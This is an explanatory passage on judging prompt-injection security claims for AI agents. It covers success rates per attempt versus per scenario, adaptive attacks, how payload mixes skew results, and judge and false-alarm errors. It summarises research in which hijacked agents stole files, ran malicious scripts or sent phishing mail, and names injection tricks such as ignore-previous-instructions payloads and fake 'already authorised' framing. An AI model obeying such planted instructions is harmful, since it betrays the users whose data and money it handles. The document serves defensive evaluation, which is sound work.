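The success rates per attempt for coding and computer use are almost the same, but the attacker broke a third of the coding scenarios and only 1 of the 14 computer-use scenarios. That one scenario accounts for all of the roughly 15 successes in 2,800 computer-use attempts (0.54%), and within it the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time. The defender has one specific weakness to fix, and describing it well requires both the overall rate and the number of scenarios broken.

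How much a security layer appears to help can also depend on whether you count attempts or scenarios. Anthropic repeated the computer-use test with an input filter that scans tool results. The rate per attempt fell by more than half, from 0.54% to 0.25%, but the number of broken scenarios stayed at one. In the coding test of another model, Claude Mythos 5, the filter lowered the rate per attempt from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Differences this small may be due to chance, but a vendor with such results could report whichever count looks better.

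### Which number of attempts fits which attacker

The right k depends on how easily the attacker can try again. Someone typing into a public chatbot spends a few seconds on each attempt and sees the answer at once, so a rate after 100 attempts is reasonable unless the operator locks accounts. When someone emails Maria's assistant, each attempt leaves a message that Maria might read, and the attacker may never learn why it failed. A rate after five or ten attempts is more realistic for this attacker.

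An attacker only has to write a payload on a public web page once, and every visit by an agent then counts as another attempt. The expected number of hijacks is the success rate per attempt multiplied by the number of visits. If the rate is 0.2% and 10,000 similar agents read the page, the payload would hijack about 20 of them, although the successes might cluster in a few kinds of deployment.

Attackers can also switch scenarios. In the invented case with two weak scenarios out of 100, an attacker who tries every scenario once has a 75% chance of at least one success. If each of the 100 scenarios had a 1% success rate, the chance would be 63%. The uneven system looked much safer when the attacker tried each scenario ten times, but it is slightly worse for a firm that any single breach would harm.

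Lockouts put a limit on k. If the mail system blocks a sender after five failed attempts, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt succeeds 4.9% of the time. Detection is less predictable, but a simple model shows its value. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker locked out for good. Each attempt then succeeds with probability p, fails and ends the attack with probability (1 − p) × d, or fails unnoticed and leaves the attacker free to try again. The chance that the attack ends in success is:

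P(eventual success) = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

| Chance of lockout after each failure | Chance of eventual success when p = 1% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 100% | 1.0% |

If each failed attempt carries only a 10% chance of lockout, the attacker's success rate is about the same as under a strict limit of ten attempts. A product that flags attacks without stopping them therefore has some value, provided that somebody acts on the flag and the attacker can't return from a new address. A campaign that runs every scenario ten times with lockouts switched off doesn't measure this effect.

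Anthropic's adaptive tests let the attacker optimise against the test scenarios over many attempts. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually don't know the deployment and that repeated attempts make detection more likely, which would make the 200-attempt figures pessimistic. But an attacker who learns from each failure can raise p along the way. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco's tests ranked 15 models differently once attackers could adapt during a conversation. An attacker who can buy the same product and run the same model can also make the failed attempts in private and send Maria only the email that worked.

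## How the choice of payloads sets the result

A real attacker can discard every payload that fails and send only the best one. A tester's success rate is an average over all the payloads in the campaign. If a campaign mixes several types of payload, its attack success rate is:

ASR = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here w is the share of runs that used a given type, and p is that type's success rate. The product can change only the p values. The testers choose the w values, so a different choice can change the result a lot even if the product stays the same.

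*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences on a small model, Qwen3-4B, with five types of fixed payload in 420 scenarios each. PromptGuard and PIGuard are input filters. The first column lists researchers' labels for different ways of writing a planted instruction.

| Payload type | ASR with no filter | ASR with PromptGuard | ASR with PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| IgnorePrev | 25.2% | 0.0% | 4.5% |
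| InjecAgent | 25.7% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| ChatInject | 46.2% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| ImportantMsgs | 27.4% | 20.0% | 0.7% |
| ToolKnow | 41.9% | 31.2% | 4.3% |
| Average | 33.3% | 10.3% | 3.3% |

Someone selling PromptGuard could test with the top three types and truthfully report an average ASR of 0.1%, against 3.9% for PIGuard. A rival could use the other two and report 25.6% for PromptGuard against 2.5% for PIGuard. A reader therefore needs to know whether the payloads would do harm if they worked, how hard they are to resist, how many techniques they use, and whether the vendor had seen them before the test.

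### Would a successful attack do harm?

Suppose 360 of the 400 runs at Maria's firm are attempts to leak the lunch rota and 40 are attempts to change the bank details on a supplier's invoice. The product stops every rota attack and misses four of the 40 invoice attacks. Its overall block rate is 99%, but it misses one in ten of the attacks that could cost the firm money.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar problem in its agent-hijacking tests on AgentDojo. CAISI gave the attacker five goals. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and the most elaborate was to email out the user's largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% within 25 attempts, but the rates for individual goals differed widely. Getting the agent to run a malicious script often worked and would be very damaging,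 because it makes other attacks possible. Stealing the files worked less often but would do far more harm than sending the harmless email, although the average gives both goals equal weight.

AgentDojo's own list of goals also left out some serious outcomes. CAISI added three: running a program from an untrusted address, stealing data in bulk, and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often complied with all three. Testing a product only on the original list would have produced no results for them.

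Harmless stand-ins like the lunch rota let testers work on live systems without risk. But a model may follow a harmless-looking instruction more readily than a request for a password, or an action checker may have a rule for passwords and none for rotas. Testers who use stand-ins should repeat at least some runs with the harmful version in a simulated environment.

A broad definition of success can have the same effect as a trivial goal. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues tried to extract three secrets from a chatbot's instructions. They counted a leak whenever a reply contained a secret, the bot's name or seven consecutive words of the instructions. In one set-up, 23 of 5,000 attacks counted as leaks. The highest severity score among them was 0.10, and revealing a single secret scores 0.30, so none of the 23 revealed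 a secret.

### Payloads that are too easy or too hard

A payload that never works against the unprotected agent can't show what the product does. Which payloads fail this way depends on the model. He et al. sent the IgnorePrev and InjecAgent payloads to Qwen3.6-27B with no added defence. None succeeded in 840 runs, though about a quarter had worked on Qwen3-4B, a smaller and older model.

Some payloads fail because the agent isn't capable of carrying out the attacker's goal. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports no successful attacks in AgentDojo's Workspace environment, with or without a defence. When asked directly, the paper's small model, Qwen2.5-7B, achieved three of the six attacker goals. For the other three, a failed attack shows only that the agent couldn't do the task. For the three it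 could achieve, the model read the planted text and carried on with the user's request, which was usually to look something up and summarise it.

Testers can drop the payloads that fail with the product off, but using the results of that same run as the baseline can make the product look more effective than it is. Suppose 100 payloads each have a 50% chance of succeeding on each run. About 50 succeed in the first run, with the product off, and the testers keep those. They then run those 50 with a product that has no effect. About 25 succeed, so the product appears to have halved the success rate. The testers can avoid this error by running the selected payloads again with the product off and using that second run as the baseline.

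Selecting difficult scenarios also changes what the rate means. For their hardest tests, He and colleagues chose 40 scenarios in which fixed payloads had already hijacked the unprotected Qwen3-4B. They describe the result as a stress test and warn against reading it as the rate over all 420 scenarios. The difficulty of these scenarios also depends on the model. The same automated attacker succeeded in 7 of them against an unprotected Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and in 37 against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B.

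### The larger collection that gave the weaker defence

Vendors often say they have tested or trained against thousands of successful attacks. Research by He and colleagues shows why that count can mislead. Developers often harden an agent by attacking it with an automated tool, keeping every payload that works, and retraining the agent on those payloads. The researchers asked whether a tool that finds more working payloads produces a stronger agent.

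RL-Hammer and PISmith are published tools that train an attacking model by rewarding it when a payload works. Each was run against Qwen3-4B in the same 560 practice scenarios. PISmith broke 385 scenarios at least once (68.75%) and collected 7,132 working payloads. RL-Hammer broke 187 (33.39%) and collected 4,282.

The researchers then retrained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection and tested both copies in the 40 difficult scenarios, which came from a different benchmark. They used three attacks that neither copy had seen. One had fixed payloads, and the other two kept rewriting their payloads for about 250 attempts per scenario. Each copy's score was its result against the most successful attack. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection was hijacked in 19 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 11 for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

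He et al. attribute the gap partly to repetition. An attacking model gets the same reward for reusing a trick as for finding a new one. If it can redirect the agent by claiming, for example, that the user's task is already finished, the reward gives it little incentive to try anything else. It can repeat that claim in hundreds of scenarios, and each success counts as a new "working payload". An agent retrained on these payloads learns to resist that trick in many wordings but may remain vulnerable to other tricks.

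Both tools include measures meant to encourage variety, but they assess only the text of the attacks. RL-Hammer's attacking model could satisfy its measures by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant words. PISmith rewards less predictable wording but reduces that reward once attacks start to succeed, which is when the attacks become repetitive.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a Llama model and with a second training method. Reinforcement learning rewards the agent for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, while supervised fine-tuning has it imitate recordings of good behaviour. They also built their own attack tool, PIPETTE-Red, which earns extra reward for new techniques. The table shows the number of scenarios, out of 40, in which the best attack succeeded after each kind of training.

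| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's collection | PISmith's collection | PIPETTE-Red's collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Llama 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Of the first two collections, PISmith's was larger on both models, but it produced the weaker agent in three of the four rows. In two of those three, the difference is only one or two scenarios, so most of the evidence comes from the first row. PIPETTE-Red's collection was the largest of all (8,299 payloads on Qwen3-4B) and produced the best agent every time, so a large collection isn't harmful in itself. The researchers say they haven't established that a lack of variety is the only cause of the gap, and the tools differed in other ways, such as how they sampled scenarios.

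The study is about training, but repetition distorts a test in much the same way. Suppose 900 of a campaign's 1,000 payloads are rewordings of one technique, and the other 100 are divided among nine other techniques. A product catches the first technique every time and each of the others half the time. Its block rate is 95%, but an attacker who tried a few techniques would soon get through. If every technique had equal weight, the block rate would be 55%.

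### Counting techniques instead of wordings

Two payloads can use the same technique but share almost no words, because much of the text is names, account numbers and task details. He and colleagues count techniques in three steps.

First, a language model reads each working payload and explains how it redirects the agent, leaving out the details of the task. A payload that combines techniques can have several explanations.

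Next, the researchers turn each explanation into a list of numbers, x, so that explanations with similar meanings have similar numbers. A program then looks for a small set of building blocks, here 32, from which it can approximately reconstruct all the explanations:

x ≈ γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + … + γ₃₂d₃₂

Each d is a building block, and each γ is the amount of that block in the explanation. The program is penalised for using many blocks at once, so most γ values are zero. Another language model gives each block a name and a description, and the researchers merge blocks that are nearly the same.

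In the last step, a language model grades how fully the known blocks explain a new payload, and the researchers convert the grade to a score from 0 to 1. A rewording of a familiar trick should score close to 1, and a new technique close to 0. PIPETTE-Red's extra reward for a working payload is 1 minus this score, so it gets almost no extra reward for repeating itself.

The same score can measure how well a collection covers attacks from other sources. The researchers tested whether techniques from each tool's collection could explain the ChatInject payloads, which none of the tools had seen. On Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20, PISmith's stopped improving early in training, and PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.60. These scores depend on the grading model, which the researchers haven't checked against human judgements.

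More simply, a buyer can ask that two people independently sort a random sample of payloads by how each one redirects the agent, then compare their groups and settle the differences. The report can then list each technique with its number of payloads and success rate. Cisco recommends a similar breakdown for AI models because they differ widely in how they handle any one strategy, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*.

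The sorted sample also gives a rough idea of how much is missing. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, divides the number of techniques that appear exactly once by the number of payloads. If 10 techniques appear once each in a sample of 200, about 5% of further payloads from the same source would use a technique not yet seen. The estimate doesn't apply to payloads from a different source, such as an attacker with other ideas.

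### Static, held-out and adaptive attacks

Testers choose static payloads before the test and don't change them. Many of these come from public lists, including AgentDojo's, so a vendor may have trained its product on the same payloads used to test it. Held-out payloads are also fixed, but the vendor hasn't seen them. In an adaptive attack, the testers revise their payloads in response to the defence.

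Holding payloads back helps only if they use different techniques from the ones the vendor has seen. If a tester takes 1,000 rewordings of one trick and gives the vendor 800, the other 200 still test the same trick. A held-out set also becomes less useful once the vendor has read the transcripts, because the vendor can fix those failures and score better next time without improving against other attacks.

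He and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "adaptive". An adaptive attacker may know how the defence works and design payloads to get past it, or may know little about the defence but keep revising payloads after seeing the results of earlier attempts. Testers should report which kind of attacker they used, how many attempts each attacker had and what the attacker could see.

NIST's tests show how much a fixed list of attacks can miss. The agent ran on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, which resisted the known attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on a random subset of the user tasks in the Workspace environment. They tested these attacks on tasks they had set aside, so they couldn't have tailored the payloads to the test tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and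 the strongest new one 81%. The 11% was correct for the old attacks but a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. Neither figure describes a current deployment, because the model is old and there was no separate security product.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested published defences with adaptive attacks. According to Narisetty and colleagues, most of the twelve defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. PromptGuard was among the defences broken, and human red-teamers reached a 100% success rate.

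Comparisons from 2026 also find higher success rates with adaptive attacks, though the size of the increase is harder to interpret. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as the PIPETTE paper, tested seven defences. For each defence, it compared the most successful static attack with the most successful adaptive attack. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with these static attacks to 41.8% with the adaptive ones. On a Llama model, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

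Some of that rise is not due to adaptation. The static attacks ran on 420 cases. Running every adaptive attack on all 420 would have taken too many resources, so those attacks ran on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable. An adaptive attacker also gets many tries at each case. A cleaner comparison would use the same 40 cases for both and give the static attacker as many different fixed payloads as the adaptive one has attempts.

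The PIPETTE paper has a comparison that avoids both problems. On Qwen3.6-27B, two defences perform almost equally against static attacks, which succeed on average 0.52% of the time against SecOPD and 0.48% against the researchers' own defence, PIPETTE. The researchers then ran the same adaptive search on both, in the same 40 scenarios and with the same limit of 248 attempts each. It broke 12 scenarios with SecOPD and 2 with PIPETTE. The static results alone would have given a buyer no reason to prefer either. The test favours PIPETTE in one respect, because the search adapted only to the results of its attempts and had no instructions for getting around PIPETTE in particular.

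SC Media reports that in Cisco's tests, the success rate rose from 2.7% with single prompts to 24.7% in conversations for GPT-5.4, and from 3.6% to 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. It fell for three Amazon models, including Nova Micro, where it went from 64.9% to 30.9%. An attacker who can adapt should do at least as well as one who can't, because they can open the conversation with the best single prompt. The fall therefore suggests that the two sets of prompts differed in more than whether the attacker could adapt.

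### Defences that held

Not every defence fails against an adaptive attacker. Deep and colleagues tested nine set-ups, including one with no defence, on a chatbot running Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. Their attacker was a language model that wrote ten prompts per round, read the replies and built on the prompts that had come closest to working.

After 25 rounds, most of the defences looked strong, with only minor leaks. The researchers then let the attacker continue for up to 500 rounds. An input filter failed at round 39. Instructions telling the model never to reveal its credentials lasted until round 49, and the best defence that relied on the model's obedience lasted until round 277. In each case the attacker got almost nothing for a long time, then extracted the secrets in a single round, so a test that stopped at round 25 would have missed these failures.

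The output filter is ordinary software that blocks any reply containing text from the chatbot's instructions. Nothing leaked in three runs of 5,000 attacks each on the filter alone, or in three more on a combination of defences that included it. (The researchers give the total as 15,000 attacks, but six runs of that size would make 30,000.) The filter works because the defender knows exactly which strings must not get out, and nothing written in an attack can make a text search ignore them.

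The zero is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers' scoring program, like the filter, searched for exact text. If the chatbot had spelled out a secret letter by letter or put it into a simple code, the filter would have missed it and the scoring program would have counted no leak. The researchers acknowledge this gap. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing. The result supports using such a filter to stop verbatim leaks of passwords and keys, but gives little reason to expect it to stop Maria's assistant from describing the lunch rota in its own words.

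It is still unclear how well action checkers resist attacks. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, in which a language model writes and updates rules, and software checks each proposed tool call against them. With Qwen2.5-7B as the agent, standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The researchers then wrote an adaptive payload that presented the attacker's action as routine and already authorised, hoping that the rule-writing model would allow it. This payload succeeded 2.6% of the time.

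The lower rate probably means that the new payload was weaker. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. A real attacker could use whichever payload worked better in each environment and, by the paper's figures, would have succeeded about 4.8% of the time. The researchers, whose company builds tools of this kind, tried only one handwritten adaptive attack on one weak model. They didn't test an attack that reaches its goal entirely through actions the rules already allow, which they name as the next thing to try. Under attack, the agent also completed fewer of its users' tasks with Progent (27.1%) than without it (45.2%).

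### Is the adaptive attacker realistic?

A vendor whose product does poorly against adaptive attacks may object that no real attacker has the advantages the test attacker had. In He and colleagues' tests, the attacker saw every tool call and its result, and had about 250 attempts at each scenario. Someone emailing Maria's assistant has neither advantage.

Evidence from the public web gives this objection some support. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes searches by Google and the security company Forcepoint that found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Google searched an archive that collects two to three billion pages a month and found pranks, attempts to influence search results, requests that AI agents stay away, and a smaller number of malicious instructions. According to @IT's *Googleが20億のWebを分析 AIを狙う「間接的プロンプトインジェクション」の実態*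 (2026), the attempts to steal data were crude, and Google saw no significant number of the advanced attacks that researchers have published. A static test with simple payloads may therefore fairly represent the attacks an agent encounters today on ordinary websites.

Google's archive is a worse guide to targeted attacks because it leaves out most social media and can't contain private email, where someone trying to rob a particular firm would plant instructions. The number of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects attacks to become more numerous and sophisticated as agents become more valuable targets and attackers automate their work. Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, which suggests that some attackers already share tools.

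The attackers in these tests were also less skilled than the objection implies. The attacker in the tests by He et al. was a model with only 4 billion parameters, which anyone can run on a good home computer, and it broke 28 of the 40 scenarios on an unprotected Qwen3.6-27B. Not every attacker needs to adapt, either. The attacks that CAISI and its British partners developed for AgentDojo's Workspace environment also worked in the other three environments, so one skilled person could develop an attack and others could copy it without knowing much about their targets.

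A firm should weigh the adaptive rate by what a successful attack would be worth to the attacker. Few people would spend a week attacking Maria's assistant if all they could reach was her lunch rota. If the assistant could pay invoices, someone might, and the firm should then judge the product by its adaptive rate.

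## Scoring errors and false alarms

All the rates so far assume that the judge scored every run correctly. But a judge can count a failed attack as a success (a false positive) or a successful attack as a failure (a false negative). A security product makes the same two kinds of mistake when it flags a harmless email or lets a malicious one through. For both, when real successes or real attacks are rare, even a small false-positive rate can produce more false positives than true positives.

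### How a judge turns 1% into 2.9%

Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it counts as successes. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. Together they determine what a report will show on average:

expected measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Suppose 10 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the judge has a true positive rate (TPR) of 90% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 2%. It would count 9 of the 10 successes, but also count about 20 of the 990 failures as successes. The report would then show about 29 successes, or 2.9%, although the true rate is 1%. About two-thirds of the reported successes would be false positives. If every attack had failed, the report would still show a success rate of about 2%.

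When the true success rate is high, the measured rate is too low, because there are more successes to miss. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that false alarms and missed successes cancel out when the true rate equals FPR ÷ (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 16.7% for this judge. Below that point the measured rate is too high, and the true rate for an agent with a working security product should be well below it.

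A judge's false positives can make a good product look worse than it is. In the earlier invented campaign, the product cut successes from 80 to 30 per 1,000 attacks, a relative reduction of 62.5%. This judge would report about 90 and 46, a reduction of 49%. A judge that misses half of all successes but has no false positives would report 40 and 15. The relative reduction would be correct, but both ASRs would be half their true values.

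Repeated attempts make false positives more damaging. If a report counts a scenario as broken when any attempt succeeds, one false positive is enough to make an unbroken scenario count as broken. With a false positive rate of 2% and independent mistakes, the judge has a 64% chance of reporting at least one success in 50 failed attempts.

### Text matches, state checks, people and models

The cheapest way to score a test is to have a program search the agent's output or its log of tool calls. The program makes no random mistakes, but it can be consistently wrong if it searches for the wrong thing. For example, Deep and colleagues' exact-text search would have missed a disguised secret.

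Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, found the opposite error in a benchmark that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use. But the user's own task often requires the same tool. An agent asked to check suppliers against a database has to query the database, whether or not it obeys a planted instruction to steal their bank details. Shaw rescored recordings of 258 attack runs by looking at what the agent did with each tool, such as where it sent an email. Successes fell from 56 (21.7%) to 3 (1.2%).

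The same benchmark reported an attack success rate of 62.8% for a small Llama model, but it had delivered only 4 of its 43 payloads and still counted the other 39 as attacks. After Shaw fixed both faults, none of the 43 attacks succeeded. Shaw, who worked alone with a small set of static payloads, warns that this result doesn't show that the model is safe. The drop from 56 successes to 3 is firmer evidence, because both counts come from the same recordings.

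AgentDojo scores attacks with a state check, which looks at what has changed by the end of the run, such as whether money has moved or an email has gone out. *AgentArmor* (2025), which proposes a defence for agents, objects that AgentDojo records a failed attack if the agent misspells the attacker's address. That is reasonable for an ASR, because the attacker got nothing, but it would be a false negative for an adversarial action rate, because the agent tried to obey. Bugs in the scoring code can also hide successes. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, a check that crashes counts as "false", so a successful attack can be recorded as a failed one.

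Neither method can tell whether a summary has been slanted in a supplier's favour. People can, but they are slow and they disagree, so testers often use a language model as the judge and compare some of its verdicts with human ones. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a benchmark of injections whose goals are close to the user's task, three experts labelled each record and the majority label counted. For one type of attack, the model judge agreed with the experts on 93 of 100 records.

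The agreement rate doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives. The benchmark's other accuracy scores imply that the judge and the experts agreed on about 31 successes and 62 failures, and disagreed on seven records. If all seven were false positives, the judge's false positive rate would be about 10%, and it would report a success rate of about 11% in a campaign with a true rate of 1%. If all seven were false negatives, its false positive rate would be zero, and it would report about 0.8% in the same campaign.

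Testers can make a model judge's task simpler by asking a narrow question. *Beyond Instruction Override* uses programs to check tool calls and a model only for free text. The model receives one extracted field, such as the emails sent to a particular person, and answers one yes-or-no question about it. Planted text elsewhere in the run can't mislead the model because it never receives that text. The benchmark asks three times and takes the majority answer, though this helps less than asking three people would, since a model on its least random setting tends to repeat its mistakes. *COPEX* (2026), another agent benchmark, uses programs for 10 types of attack and a model judge for most tests of the other 15. Its judge reads the whole transcript, which provides more context but also exposes the judge to the attacker's text.

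*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how badly model judges can score jailbreaks. The researchers attacked four open models and collected responses that one judge had flagged as harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these responses and found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so nearly four in five were false alarms. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses. Four other judges, tested on labelled responses from this collection, did only slightly better than chance on average.

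The collection leaves out nearly all the plain refusals, which judges usually score correctly, so the judges' accuracy over a whole campaign would be higher. But the flagged responses are the ones a campaign would report as successes. False positives were a particular problem for an attack called Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and has a judge pick the response that looks most harmful.

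A simple way to look for false positives is to run the test without payloads. In *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of injections in long documents, the attacker's goal was met without an attack in 3% of cases for one model reviewing papers and 2% for another summarising email. A model can write a favourable review without being told to. A run without payloads can't reveal mistakes that the payload itself causes, for example when the judge sees the attacker's address in a reply and assumes that the agent sent something there.

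### Two equal systems that score 0.46 and 0.60

The same judge can make different mistakes on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge correctly scores 80% of each system's responses.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Judge's FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
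| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected measured rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

System B looks considerably more vulnerable only because the judge reads its responses differently. Something similar has happened with real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often marked one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

Scoring errors can distort a comparison between runs with the product on and off, because the product can change what the judge reads. Suppose 3% of attacks succeed either way. With the product off, the judge detects 90% of successful attacks but also counts 5% of failed attacks as successes, so the reported success rate is 7.6%. With the product on, a standard notice replaces the agent's reply in every run where the attack would have failed anyway. The judge never mistakes the notice for a success and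 still detects 90% of the real ones, so the reported rate is 2.7%. The vendor could then announce a 64% fall in successful attacks, even though the product stopped none.

### Correcting a measured rate

If the judge's error rates are known, the formula can be turned round:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For the first example this gives (2.88% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%), or 1%. Lee and colleagues recommend this correction for model judges and trace it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the original formula to set a pass mark. A buyer who will accept a true rate of at most 1% should look for a measured rate of at most 2.9% from this judge.

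The error rates are hard to estimate because people have to label a sample of runs, and at low success rates a small mistake in the FPR has a large effect. If the FPR in the example were really 1.5%, the true rate would be 1.6%. If it were 2.5%, the true rate would be 0.4%, and at 3% the formula gives a negative number. By Lee and colleagues' method, people would have to label about 1,000 failed attacks to reduce the margin of error from the FPR to one percentage point, which is still as large as the success rate being estimated.

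When successes are this rare, it is easier to have someone read all 29 runs that the judge flagged, which would show that 9 were real successes. That removes the false positives, and a rough estimate of the judge's true positive rate (TPR) can then account for the successes it missed. A TPR of 90% gives an estimated total of 9 ÷ 0.9 = 10 successes, and a TPR of 80% gives about 11.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes two cases in which the correction fails. The first is when the judge's TPR and FPR are nearly equal, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero, which greatly magnifies small errors. The second is when the error rates were measured on a different system. Fiedler used a model to grade two models' answers to biology questions, and the judge's TPR exceeded its FPR by 0.38 for one model but only 0.09 for the other. In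 the harder of the two subjects tested, using one model's error rates for both gave a confident result that the better model was worse. Testers of a security product should therefore label separate samples of runs with the product on and with it off.

### When the product flags harmless traffic

A product that blocked everything would have a perfect block rate, but it would stop all of Maria's work as well as every attack on her assistant. *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, notes that it is easy to build a detector that catches every attack, or one that never raises a false alarm, but hard to build one that does both. A block rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate, which here is the share of harmless items the product flags.

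A false-positive rate that looks low can still produce too many false alarms to review. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are malicious. A product that detects 95% of malicious actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would raise 9 or 10 true alarms a day and about 10,000 false ones. Reviewing a day's alarms at one minute each would take about 167 hours, and only about one in 1,050 would be real.

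| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8.7% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 48.7% |

Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly help, since it would add only one true alarm every two days.

A red-team campaign can hide this problem because attacks make up so much of its traffic. If the testers send 500 attacks and 500 harmless items, the same product raises 475 true alarms and 5 false ones, so the vendor can truthfully say that 99% of its alerts were real attacks.

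The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a test for it. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies it to software that watches computer systems for break-ins, and argues that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such software. A fuller version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes a hypothetical small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if the software caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 harmless records, just about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 2% would be real.

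Axelsson also asked how many false alarms people will put up with. He found no experiments on computer security, so he turned to studies of operators at places like power stations and paper mills. He concluded that most operators would lose all faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false. If the same is true of security staff, even the last row of the table would be barely acceptable.

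The share of alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are. If one email in 100 is malicious, about half the alarms from a product with 95% detection and a 1% false-positive rate will be false. A buyer therefore needs a rough idea of how much of her own traffic is hostile before she can estimate the workload from a vendor's detection and false-positive rates.

### Lost tasks

A false alarm does more harm when the product blocks an action than when it only sends an alert. Most tasks involve several actions, and one wrong block can make the whole task fail. If a task takes 20 harmless actions and each has an independent 1% chance of being blocked, the product will interrupt about 18% of such tasks. Testers can measure the harm by comparing how many tasks the agent completes with and without the product.

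In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) did this for several defences using GPT-4o, an old model. PI Detector flags suspected injections in tool results. Sanitizer, the researchers' own defence, uses a language model to rewrite tool results without the suspicious parts. The tests used AgentDojo and τ-bench, a benchmark of conversational tasks.

| Benchmark and defence | ASR | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
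|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, none | 57.7% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| AgentDojo, PI Detector | 8.0% | 41.5% | 21.1% |
| AgentDojo, Sanitizer | 0.0% | 74.1% | 69.2% |
| τ-bench, none | 56.1% | 51.7% | 47.4% |
| τ-bench, PI Detector | 0.0% | 6.9% | 5.7% |
| τ-bench, Sanitizer | 0.0% | 59.1% | 63.9% |

On τ-bench, both defences stopped every attack, but the agent could do almost nothing with PI Detector in place. The two would look equal in a report that gave only the ASR. The last column matters too, because attacks can stop an agent from finishing its work even when nothing blocks it. On AgentDojo, Sanitizer raised completion under attack by 19 percentage points. Sanitizer was less effective against stronger attacks, including adaptive ones, which succeeded 30% of the time in AgentDojo's Slack environment.

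Bhagwatkar and colleagues report no false positives for Sanitizer, but when there was no attack, the agent's completion rate on AgentDojo tasks was nine points lower with Sanitizer than without it. Some of that drop may be chance. The researchers examined nine tasks that had got worse and attributed seven to the agent's own mistakes. In the other two, Sanitizer had removed text that the agent needed, which a user would call a false positive.

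The check that decides whether an agent completed its task can also be wrong. In one AgentDojo task, the agent has to send someone a summary, and the check marks the task as failed if the person receives more than one new message, even if one is the correct summary. In other tasks, the payload overwrites information the agent needs, such as the amounts on a bill. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues fixed these faults, GPT-4o's completion rate without a defence rose from 60.9% to 72.2% under one type of attack.

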